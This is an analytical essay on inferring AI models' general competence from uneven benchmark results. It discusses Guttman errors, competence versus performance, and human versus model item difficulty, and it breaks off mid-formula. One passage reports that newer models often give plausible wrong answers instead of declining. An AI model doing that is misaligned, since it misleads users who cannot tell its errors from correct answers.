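# What can be inferred about general competence when an AI model solves hard problems and fails easy ones

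## The question and its vocabulary

AI models often solve problems that experts cannot, yet fail problems that most people find easy. An evaluator who sees both results from one model has to decide what they imply about its general competence, meaning its underlying capacity to do a broad range of tasks. The evaluator could overestimate this competence by relying on the successes or underestimate it by relying on the failures.

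Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, is a well-documented case. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, it solved 88% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave the same model 85 questions about pictures. Some ask how many separate regions of one kind an aerial photograph contains. Others ask the test-taker to follow a curve through its crossings and list the labelled points along the way. Three people who took the whole test averaged 96.1%, while Fable 5 scored 3.5%, or three questions out of 85. On the five region-counting questions, the three people made no mistakes and Fable 5 got none right.

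Some of that gap may come from how the evaluators ran the two tests. Epoch AI used its standard scaffold, the software that manages a model's work on a problem. Zhang and colleagues gave the models a question and a picture, with no tools. When they tried coding agents, which can write and run their own image-analysis programs, accuracy rose substantially, to between 24.7% and 50.6%, but remained far below human accuracy.

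A model can also fail questions much simpler than one about a photograph of tangled rope. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, asked an OpenAI model for the product of 127 and 82 and told it to reply with only the number. The model answered 10,314 instead of 10,414. It also gave the wrong answer when asked whether the string 11000 contains an even or odd number of ones. Sato contrasts these errors with the model's ability to write complex fluid-dynamics simulations, but asserts that ability without testing it. The Fable 5 case is better evidence because its success and its failure both come from tests.

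The contrast is wider across the field as a whole. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, a famous question about how little room one needs to turn a needle. On the same day, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good and its founder, Gardner, released *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), with results on seven AI products that American voters were using before the midterm elections. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were out of date or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter. Claude, for instance, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional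 district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). McQue (2026) covered the study for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

OpenAI's research models produced the proofs, while consumer products from five companies gave the voting answers. Together, the two announcements give a fair picture of what AI could and could not do in October 2026. But they are not evidence about the competence of any single model, because nobody gave one model both tasks.

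The popular word for this unevenness is "jagged". Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, who used it in a post on X to describe models' uneven performance across tasks. The older phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. Karpathy's phrase describes a model, while the older one describes how using a model affects people's work. Neither phrase explains the unevenness or establishes what an evaluator should conclude from it.

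### Items, scores and response patterns

An item is one question or task in a test, and the evaluator usually marks it passed or failed. Sato's multiplication and a FrontierMath problem are both items. A benchmark is a fixed collection of items with a rule for marking them, so that evaluators can give many models the same test and compare the results. The score is the number or percentage of items a model passes. The response pattern is the full list of passes and failures. Evaluators can order the items from easiest to hardest and write the pattern as a row of 1s and 0s, where 1 is a pass.

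A score contains much less information than a pattern. Five items allow 32 patterns and only six scores, from 0 to 5. A score of 0 or 5 leaves no doubt about the pattern, but ten different patterns give a score of 3. Two of them belong to a pair of invented models, A and B:

| | Item 1 (easiest) | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 (hardest) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 out of 5 |
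| Model B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 out of 5 |

Most people would judge these two models differently. Model A resembles a student partway through a course. It passes items up to a certain difficulty and fails harder ones, so one can guess fairly well how it would do on a sixth item of known difficulty. Model B is puzzling because it failed item 1 but passed item 5, and anyone who heard only one of those results would predict the other wrongly. Its score of 3 out of 5 is too high if its hard passes are misleading, and too low if its easy failures are.

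Testing specialists call a pair of items a Guttman error, after the sociologist Louis Guttman, when the test-taker fails the easier item and passes the harder one. Model A has no Guttman errors. Model B fails items 1 and 2 and passes items 3, 4 and 5. Each of its two failures forms an error with each of its three passes, so it has six errors, the most possible with a score of 3. Most of the ten patterns with that score fall between these extremes. For example, 11010 contains one error, because the test-taker fails item 3 and passes item 4.

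The count measures how far a pattern departs from the expected order, but it doesn't identify the cause. It also depends on which order is expected. If the items that people find hardest were the easiest for a machine, ordering them by difficulty for the machine would reverse the list. B's pattern would then become 11100 and A's 00111, and the six errors would be A's instead of B's.

Real results are rarely as stark as A and B, but equal scores with different patterns do occur. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, from the coding-tool company Cline, reports how several models scored on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six problems worth seven points each. Three models reached a best score of 30 out of 42. DeepSeek V4 Flash earned 4 points on the second problem and 2 on the sixth, while MiMo V2.5 Pro earned 2 on the second and 4 on the sixth. The sixth problem is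 by custom among the hardest, so MiMo's result leans slightly towards B's pattern, but a difference of two points on a single problem is too small to support much of a conclusion about either model. It is also not obvious that equal scores should mean equal ability, because the statistical models of item response theory, which estimate ability from responses, do not all give A and B the same estimate.

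Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. If item 5 was in B's training data, B may have passed it from memory. *MathArena* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, draws its problems from newly released competitions to avoid this. A perturbation is a change an evaluator makes to an item, such as rewording it or adding an irrelevant clause, to see whether the model still succeeds.

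Elicitation is the prompts, tools, attempts and training that an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do, and it can change a score a lot. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the organisation ARC Prize on how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performed on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 63%, and 99% when ARC Prize ran it through a different harness, the software that connects the model to the test.

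A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. In September 2026, the journalist 李 (2026) reports in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

### Why the answer matters

Someone who uses a model at work needs to know whether it will get the current task right, and an average over many tasks is a poor guide to that. Sato imagines a system that trades on sophisticated financial theory, gets 127 × 82 wrong and loses a great deal of money. A user who had seen only B's success on item 5 would give it item 1 without checking the answer, which would be wrong.

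Gans uses the example of a bridge to show why an accurate average can mislead. The bridge's spans alternate between 2 metres, which is safe, and 8 metres, which is dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. The spans represent the gaps between the things a model knows, and a task picked at random is more likely to land in a wide gap than in a narrow one. The example assumes that tasks fall evenly along the bridge and that the walker cannot see the spans. Users who have learned where a model fails can avoid those tasks, and they may find an uneven model very useful. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) gives roughly this advice about GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model. In Mowshowitz's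 view, it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted, so it is most useful to people who can arrange their work around that weakness.

The ranking of models may also depend on the choice of test items. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved about 75% of the hardest FrontierMath tier, well behind Fable 5. It was ahead on the picture questions, with nine correct answers to Fable 5's three, though both scores are so low that the order means little. Combining many benchmarks into one number, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, gives a single ranking but hides such reversals. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on this index by 166 to 164, but trails by 164 to 167 on the version for software engineering. A company choosing a programming assistant by the overall index would therefore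 pick the model with the lower engineering score. Whether any single number can represent a model's ability depends on whether that ability is one thing or an uneven profile, and researchers disagree about this.

The stakes are highest when an evaluator has to judge whether a model is dangerous. The evaluator rules a dangerous capability in by concluding that the model has it, and rules it out by concluding that the model lacks it. Suppose the five items are the steps of a cyberattack, in order of difficulty, and the developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores 4 or more. Models A and B both score below 4, so the developer releases them with ordinary safeguards. An attacker who can do only items 1 and 2 without help can also do item 3 with model A, but then gets stuck. With model B, the same attacker can do all five. B's failures on the easy items lowered its score but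 give no protection here, because the attacker can already do those steps. This assumes that B's three passes reflect an ability that carries over to a real target. If B had only memorised the answers to those test items, the attacker would gain nothing from it, and stronger safeguards would restrict legitimate users for no benefit.

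## Competence and performance: three claims that cannot all be true

Model B, the invented model that failed the two easiest items on a test of five and passed the three hardest, is difficult to judge because three plausible claims about it conflict:

1. Model B solved the hard items, so it has the ability they require.
2. Whoever has the ability for the hard items has the ability for the easy ones.
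3. Model B failed the easy items, so it lacks the ability they require.

If B can do the hard items, and anyone who can do those can do the easy ones, then B can do the easy ones, which contradicts claim 3. Any two of the claims are consistent, so rejecting one resolves the contradiction, but B's results don't determine which one to reject. An evaluator may also need to reject different claims for different items, since B could have guessed item 5 and misread item 1.

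The three claims don't conflict if "ability" means different things in different claims. Suppose it means getting an item right at least once in claim 1, and getting items of that kind right nearly every time in claim 3. B could then be able to do all five items in the first sense but none in the second. Some disputes about whether a model "can" do arithmetic may come from using "can" in these two senses.

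### What giving up each claim involves

An evaluator who rejects claim 1 accepts that B answered correctly without having the ability, and has to explain how. B may have guessed, remembered the test, or used a shortcut that worked on those items. The evaluator should then expect B to do badly on new items of the same kind. The same doubt applies to other models. Model A also passed item 3, and its tidy response pattern doesn't prove that it didn't remember the answer.

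Rejecting claim 2 means holding that the hard items don't require what the easy ones require. This is hard to defend when the steps needed for the easier item are a proper subset of those needed for the harder one. Multiplying 127 by 82 on paper includes working out 2 × 7, so someone who does the long multiplication this way can do the short one. Solving a FrontierMath problem doesn't include counting the regions in an aerial photograph, so claim 2 is easy to reject in that case. But the evaluator can then no longer use success on FrontierMath to draw any conclusion about simpler tasks of other kinds.

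That inference usually works for people. According to the blog post *Performance and Competence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks it fails for machines. In his view, a person who can do one intellectually demanding task can probably do many others, but a machine's success at one is no sign of general competence. Someone who agrees with Brooks keeps claim 2 as a rule of thumb for people and drops it for AI models.

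An evaluator who rejects claim 3 holds that B has the ability to solve the easy items but that something stopped it from showing this. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists possible causes such as random variation in the model's output, ambiguous wording, and software that misreads the answer. For these reasons the paper treats a single failed item as "an observation rather than a diagnosis". The evaluator should then expect B to pass items 1 and 2, and others like them, once the obstacle is gone.

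It isn't always clear whether a change removes an obstacle or adds an ability. Coding agents did much better on Zhang and colleagues' picture questions than models without tools did. One evaluator could conclude that the tools brought out an ability the models already had, and another that a model with tools is a different system that can do things the model alone can't. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) recommends recording the tested system separately from the test conditions, such as settings, tools and computing budget. This makes it easier to see where the two evaluators disagree but doesn't settle which of them is right.

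### Competence and performance

Anyone who rejects claim 1 or claim 3 separates what a system can do from what it did. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction in 1965 for speakers of a language, and Firestone (2020) applied it to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Competence is a system's underlying knowledge, the internal rules and states that explain a capacity. Performance is how the system behaves when called on to use that knowledge.

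A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim". One who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses has run out of working memory but still knows the grammar. Someone who speaks only English and can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks the knowledge. Only the last of these failures comes from missing competence. Firestone saw the same problem in interpreting machines' failures, and mentions systems that easily solved college-level mathematics yet could fail to add up seven ones.

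"Knowledge" may sound too human a word for a language model. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance and competence without it. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Performance doesn't always reflect competence. A student who cheats can perform well without it, and a student who panics can perform badly despite having it. This definition of competence doesn't specify which conditions are ideal or how often a system has to succeed under them.

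### What it takes to have an ability

Philosophers have studied a similar problem in their work on ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives Anthony Kenny's counterexample to the simplest view, that anyone who has done a thing is able to do it. A hopeless darts player hits the bullseye once in a lifetime and can't do it again. The player was able to hit it in a weak sense, just as anyone who rolls a six was able to roll one. But an evaluator wants to know about an ability that the test-taker has some control over.

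In another of Kenny's examples, someone with a pack of cards can, on request, pick one that is either red or black. It doesn't follow that they can pick a red one on request, or a black one. Similarly, a person who guesses on 400 questions with four options each will score about 100 nearly every time, without being able to answer any particular question. A stable score therefore doesn't imply a stable ability to answer any of the questions.

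A more promising idea is that having an ability means that you would succeed if you tried. The standard difficulty is a good golfer who misses an easy putt. The golfer tried and failed, so on a literal reading they lack the ability, which seems wrong. Defenders reply by distinguishing general from specific ability. A trained tennis player without a racquet has the general ability to serve, but not the specific ability to serve at that moment. The golfer likewise had the general ability to sink easy putts and lacked only the specific ability to sink that one.

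An ability can be general even if it works in few circumstances. A player who can serve only on a windless day, on a good court, still has a general ability to serve. Claims about a model's competence concern general ability in this sense. A user with a task waiting is more interested in the model's specific ability to do that task in the present circumstances.

Another way to deal with the golfer is to require a minimum success rate. The philosopher Romy Jaster's view, in simplified form, is that people have an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a similar definition for language models. A problem is within a model's capability only if the model's probability of solving it reaches a set minimum, which excludes lucky guesses. Both definitions give the right answer for the golfer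 and the darts player. They work less well for a student who has memorised the answers to a test, because the student succeeds every time if the relevant situations are the questions on that test.

Harding and Sharadin, whose work Carro and colleagues draw on, add a condition that deals with this case. On their account, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it tried. More exactly, there must be some background conditions, such as a way of prompting the model, under which its output is reliably correct across many items when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. "Trying" doesn't require intentions. An evaluator can test for it by changing the item. If a model answers 57 to 23 + 34 because it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the sign. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything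 gets the original item right but still answers 57 when the number changes. Its original answer was not an attempt at addition, so it isn't evidence that the model can add.

The accounts differ on the three cases as follows:

| | Expert who slips | Student who memorised the answers | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single result decides | Lacks the ability | Has it | Has it for items 3 to 5, lacks it for items 1 and 2 |
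| Success rate | Has it | Has it on the old questions only | Too few attempts to tell |
| Conditional account | Has it | Lacks it, because the answers don't change when the questions do | Unknown until someone varies the items and the conditions |

If a single result decides competence, claims 1 and 3 are true by definition and claim 2 must be false of B. Few people would accept this rule, because it also implies that a mathematician who makes one arithmetic mistake can't do arithmetic.

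The better accounts don't yield a verdict on B, and five results provide little evidence for one. Suppose B normally passes 90% of easy items. If its attempts are independent, it fails two in a row with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Suppose instead that the hard items have four options each and B guessed. It gets all three right with probability 1/64, or about 1.6%. Both explanations require an unlikely coincidence, and the evaluator can't tell from the test which is correct, or whether the cause was something other than chance. Twenty new versions of item 1 would be more useful. A model that fails one time in ten would pass about 18, while one that guesses among four options would pass about five.

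Harding and Sharadin also allow for narrower capabilities, tied to the setting where a model will be used. The student who memorised the old test can't do the subject, but is competent for a job where only those questions come up.

Their account makes claim 3 hard to establish. A model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under even one set of conditions, so to show that it lacks the capability, an evaluator has to rule out every set of conditions, and nobody can test them all. A model that never tries is also hard to assess. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a person so averse to red sweets that they can't bring themselves to choose one, although they would take one if they did choose to. It seems wrong to say that this person is able to take the sweet. A model whose training stopped it from ever attempting hate speech, whatever the prompt, would be a similar case, and the evaluator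 would have no attempts to judge.

None of these accounts establishes claim 2, because they all define one ability at a time. Unless the easy task is part of the hard one, only evidence about models can show whether a model with one ability also has another.

### Reading too much into success and into failure

An evaluator who applies claim 1 too readily will overestimate models. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* quotes a group of AI scholars who warn that solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad doesn't show that a system has expert-level mathematical reasoning, which also requires common sense, adaptability and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. AI models have since proved research-level results such as the local smoothing conjecture, so doubts about what they can achieve in mathematics have held up poorly.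 The warning about the inference still holds, because an olympiad score alone was never enough to show that a model could do research.

Millière and Rathkopf think researchers have paid too little attention to the error of underestimating models' competence. Psychologists use the competence/performance distinction to explain both why people fail at tasks despite having the competence and why they succeed without it, but researchers who study language models use it almost only to explain away successes. Millière and Rathkopf suspect this comes from a reasonable wish to avoid anthropomorphism, the unjustified attribution of human qualities to a model. They call the opposite fault anthropocentric bias, which means holding models to human standards without justifying those standards and refusing to recognise a competence that differs from the human one.

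This bias takes two forms. "Auxiliary oversight" is the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of the competence under test, when something incidental to that competence may have caused it. "Mechanistic chauvinism" is the assumption that a model which succeeds by a method people don't use isn't really competent. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the second with addition. A model with a general procedure for adding can add, however strange the procedure would look to a person, whereas one that looks up memorised sums in a table can't, because it has no way to work out a new sum. Competence in a model, as in a student, depends on how far the method generalises.

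It can be hard to say which demands of a task are incidental to the competence being tested. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell repeated the task with a scrambled alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general competence in analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which those models did badly without a programming tool. Both sides accepted that performance fell, but they disagreed about whether counting is part of the competence or a separate demand that interfered with it. Millière and Rathkopf note that people also have to keep track of positions, but that this may not hold them back, especially when they can look at the scrambled alphabet as they work.

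An evaluator can also underestimate a model by comparing it with people at their best. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Evaluators can avoid this by giving people the same test, as Zhang and colleagues did with their picture questions.

### Whether an unseen competence explains anything

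One objection is that if a model can have a competence it never reliably shows, an evaluator can credit it with anything and blame every failure on some obstacle. No result would count against the claim, and the word "competence" would add nothing to the list of passes and failures. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* observes a related problem in philosophy, where most theories that appeal to abilities use them as "unexplained explainers".

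A claim about competence is worth making when it predicts what will happen under changed conditions. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) argue that evaluators need to describe artificial systems by their abilities to compare them, but that these descriptions should still predict performance on tasks. They understand an ability as a disposition to succeed that can show itself in many ways. If B has the ability that item 1 requires, it should succeed on other items that need the same ability, not only on a reworded item 1.

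*Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) offers modest evidence that this can work. The researchers took models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, tested them on eight capabilities relevant to that task, and used the results to predict their accuracy on texts from a new domain. The capability tests helped more than the other predictors they tried, but in some cases models that were better at a capability did worse on the new texts. The experiment was exploratory and covered a single task. It supports sorting items by the ability they seem to need, but it doesn't show that a hidden competence exists.

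Psychology has clearer cases in which researchers removed a suspected obstacle to see whether it was hiding a competence. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Psychologists suspected that the cause was poor control of the hands, so they used a test that needed no hands. They found that babies look longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. Firestone contrasts this with Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee. Researchers thought that chimpanzees might have a capacity for language but the wrong vocal tract for speech, so they raised Nim in a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Removing the obstacle did not produce the predicted success, so it became more reasonable to conclude that the competence was missing.

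The same reasoning can justify claim 3 for a machine. Firestone describes a study in which nine image-recognition networks, of a kind older than today's models, had to judge whether two shapes were the same. All nine performed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples to learn the task, and the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. The pictures were simple, and the networks had the same two possible answers as the people, so few superficial explanations for the failure remained. Firestone accepts that another test might still reveal the ability, but anyone who credits these networks with it would have to propose a specific obstacle and show that they succeed without it.

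## Difficulty: easy and hard for whom

Claim 2, that whoever can do the hard items can do the easy ones, assumes an order of difficulty. Evaluators usually base that order on how hard people find the items, and the order may be different for a model.

Researchers rank test items by difficulty in three ways. They measure human difficulty by the share of people who fail an item, the time people need to solve it, or experts' ratings. Model difficulty is how hard an item is for a population of AI models, which researchers estimate from the models' answers. Nested difficulty ranks one item as easier than another when solving the second includes solving the first. For example, 2 × 7 is easier than 127 × 82 because working out 127 × 82 on paper includes working out 2 × 7. Most pairs of items in an ordinary test have no nested order, because neither solution contains the other.

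Results from a word puzzle show why it matters whose order of difficulty is used. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) gave AI models 58 puzzles from Spelling Bee, a daily game in the *New York Times*. The player sees seven letters, one of them compulsory, and lists as many words of four or more letters as possible. Tuck and Verma tested 39 configurations, each a model with a particular setting for how much it could write or reason. Five of the puzzles had "data" among their answers. On average, 91% of human players found it, while the configurations missed it 94% of the time.

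Suppose a model misses "data" but finds another word in the same puzzle, one that 30% of people and 60% of the configurations find. This is a Guttman error on the human scale, because the model failed the easier word and passed the harder one, but not on the model scale, where "data" is the harder word. The nested scale doesn't apply, since finding one word is not a step in finding the other.

Changing the scale makes the model's failure on "data" less surprising. An evaluator who learns that most models miss the word no longer needs a special explanation, such as bad luck, for why this one did. But a user who needs the word still doesn't get it.

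### Whether larger models stop failing easy items

The best-known study of this question is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). Zhou and colleagues tested three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, which came from an international research collaboration. Each family included models of different sizes, some with extra training to follow instructions.

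Zhou and colleagues tested the models on five kinds of task: adding numbers, solving anagrams, answering questions about places, answering science questions, and rearranging information into a requested form. For each, they chose a measure of human difficulty, such as the number of carries in an addition or letters in an anagram. They also asked people how hard the items were, to check that these measures matched human expectations. They then sorted the models' responses into correct answers, wrong answers, and refusals or evasions.

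The models succeeded less often on items that people find harder. Larger and more heavily trained models got more items right overall, but they still had no range of easy items that they always got right, so users had to check even the answers to easy items. The newer models evaded fewer questions than the older ones and often gave a plausible wrong answer instead.

Making no errors on easy items is a demanding standard. A model that fails 1% of them has a 63% chance of failing at least one in a test of 100, and people also make slips in addition. The study's error rates are also out of date, since the newest model it tested was GPT-4. Sato's example of GPT-5.2 getting 127 × 82 wrong fits the finding, but a single example is not enough to replicate it.

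### How closely the human and model orders agree

More recent studies have compared difficulty for models and for people item by item. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 language models questions from four exams and estimated each question's difficulty for models from which models got it right. They compared this with its difficulty for real students using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

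In the table, hard and easy questions are those in the hardest and easiest thirds for students.

| Exam | Correlation between student and model difficulty | Hard questions that over 90% of models solved | Easy questions that fewer than half of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
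| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The very low correlation for the medical exam doesn't mean that the order of difficulty differs between models and students. At least 90% of the models solved about three quarters of the medical questions, which left few differences in difficulty to rank. A harder exam or weaker models might have given a higher correlation.

The last two columns show that many questions that students found hard were easy for nearly all the models, but there were very few that students found easy and most models failed. This was true even though the models included weak ones such as Llama 2 7B, which got only 23% of the SAT mathematics questions right. So if a model fails a question that students find easy on one of these exams, most models probably pass that question. Ranking questions by their difficulty for models instead of students would seldom remove the Guttman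 error, so the evaluator should look for a cause in that model or that attempt.

This may not hold for other kinds of test. Examiners wrote these questions for students, and the SAT reading and writing set left out questions that depended on a figure. Zhang and colleagues' picture questions are easy for people but hard for every model the team tested. How often an evaluator finds such items depends on which tests the evaluator uses.

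Spelling Bee also has words that are easy for people and hard for models. Human and model difficulty correlated at between 0.28 and 0.42, depending on the model, similar to most of the exams. But besides "data", the models nearly always missed "loll", "illicit", "annotation" and "toon", each of which more than 80% of players found. Tuck and Verma hypothesize, but did not test, that models rely too much on how common letter sequences are and so pass over words with doubled or repeated letters.

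Weak models account for much of the average miss rate, but not all of it. Of the 39 configurations, 30 were versions of Qwen3, an open model family that did poorly on the puzzles. A 94% miss rate means that only about 2.4 of the 39 configurations found "data" in a typical puzzle. Even if all of those were among the nine stronger configurations, from Anthropic and OpenAI, those nine still missed it at least 73% of the time. People had some advantage, however, because the game offers hints, such as a list of the first two letters of each remaining word, and Tuck and Verma's figures don't separate players who used them.

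Difficulty ratings give a similar result. *RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a project that rewrites problems to make them harder for models, tested 35 models on 2,000 difficult mathematics questions. Each question had a difficulty rating on a scale from Art of Problem Solving, a community for competition mathematics. Accuracy tended to fall as difficulty rose, with a correlation of about −0.52 between the level on the scale and the models' average accuracy at that level.

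That figure compares only a small number of levels. The paper's two correlation coefficients are consistent with a scale of ten levels, and with so few, a correlation this strong would appear more than one time in ten even if the two orders were unrelated. For individual questions, the correlation between rating and error rate was 0.34. This is weaker, but it is based on 2,000 questions, so it better indicates how well a rating predicts the error rate on a single question. The questions were all fairly hard, which probably lowered the correlation, because it is easier to rank a simple sum against an olympiad problem than to rank two olympiad problems.

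Li, Chen and colleagues asked models how hard the exam questions were, giving them the correct answers to help them judge. The models' estimates had an average correlation of only 0.28 with student difficulty. Stronger models were not reliably better, with GPT-5 averaging 0.34 and the older GPT-4.1 averaging 0.44. The models' estimates tended to agree more with one another than with the students' results. The estimates also predicted the models' own mistakes poorly. Given one question a model got wrong and one it got right, the model had rated the question it missed as harder only 56% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.

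### Human solving time

Human solving time can measure difficulty over a much wider range than an exam can. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) analysed 3,840 attempts by 26 model configurations at 50 problems from a website where people combine mathematics and programming to find a single number. Failures became more common as human solving time rose.

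A simple formula described the fall quite well. Suppose a model has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in each unit of a task's length, with human solving time as the measure of length. Its chance of success then falls exponentially:

p(success) = e^(ct), with c below zero,

where t is the human solving time. For GPT-5.4, the model with the fullest results, this chance halves about every four hours. The formula therefore gives it about an 84% chance on a one-hour problem, 50% on a four-hour problem and 25% on an eight-hour problem.

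Holmes and Schmitt divided each configuration's problems into six groups by solving time and fitted the curve to the groups' average success rates. In the median case, the curve accounted for 92% of the variation between groups. Averaging over a group hides the individual problems that are unexpectedly easy or hard for a model, so this figure isn't comparable with the much weaker exam correlations. An evaluator can use solving time to predict how a model will do on a batch of two-hour problems with more confidence than how it will do on any one of them.

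They also asked how much harder a problem becomes for a model when it becomes harder for people. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had proposed that the effort machines need grows faster than the effort people need. Holmes and Schmitt tested this with the relation

machine effort = a × (human time)^b,

where they measured machine effort by the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that a model generates per correct answer. On Gowers's proposal b would be above 1, but it was below 1 for 20 of the 25 configurations they could fit. GPT-5.4's value was 0.644, so a problem that takes people ten times as long costs the model about 4.4 times as many tokens. By this measure the two orders of difficulty broadly agree, but the distances between items are different.

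The comparison leaves out problems that were too hard for the model to solve at least half the time. Models may also have an advantage because they write code quickly, while people spend much of their time on these problems writing it. The human times are also rough, because the website starts timing when it publishes a problem, whether or not a solver has started. Holmes and Schmitt therefore averaged the five fastest solvers' times, which probably underestimates how long most strong solvers would need.

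The most influential use of solving time comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 software tasks and 26 models. It estimated each task's difficulty for the models and fitted a curve relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time. The curve was free to bend, but would be a straight line if METR's assumption held.

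The time people needed for a task predicted how difficult it was for the models well over the whole set, which ranged from a few seconds to about 30 hours. But between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty barely rose with human time, and a task that took people 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for the models than one that took 3. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Versions of the analysis that allowed for this flat stretch also made better predictions for tasks left out of the fitting.

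Failing a task that takes people 3 minutes and passing one that takes them 25 is a Guttman error when tasks are ranked by human time. But the two tasks are almost equally difficult for models, and a model with an even chance on each would produce this result a quarter of the time if its attempts were independent. Failing a 3-minute task and passing a 5-hour one is much more surprising, because the 5-hour task is harder by both measures.

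Some of the flatness may come from errors in the human times, which would make the relation look weaker than it is. METR usually had about four engineers attempt each task, but for 29% of the tasks it had no usable measurement and used an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian took the times as given. They cite studies that found human time a poor predictor of AI success in other areas, including video understanding and a broad range of office and other economically useful work, so the strong overall relation may hold only for software.

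Even an accurate scale of model difficulty describes an average over many models, and a single model can depart from it. Nguyen and Fithian looked at repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. If human time and the model's general level explained everything except chance, about 60% of these sets of attempts should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. A model that fails a short task therefore tends to fail it again, even when its general level suggests it should usually pass. Each model finds some tasks unusually hard, and these cannot be identified from either the human order or the average model order.

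### When the easy item is part of the hard one

When difficulty is nested, we don't need to choose whose difficulty order to use, because claim 2 follows from how the items are built. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) created ConsisEval, presented in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, to test whether models' behavior fits claim 2.

They took 732 easy questions from existing benchmarks: 298 three-step school mathematics problems, 164 short programming problems, and 270 instructions with one checkable condition, such as a maximum number of words. GPT-4 then wrote several harder versions of each. Human annotators chose the best version, corrected it where necessary, and checked that it required all the steps or knowledge needed for the easy question, and more. In one pair, the easy question says that John has two houses with three bedrooms each and asks for the number of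 bedrooms. The hard question adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows. The natural way to answer the hard question is to solve the easy one first, 2 × 3 = 6, and then double the result.

Yang and colleagues then estimated how likely a model was to answer each question correctly, by asking it repeatedly. They combined these probabilities in a consistency score:

consistency score = Σ P(easy) P(hard) / Σ P(hard),

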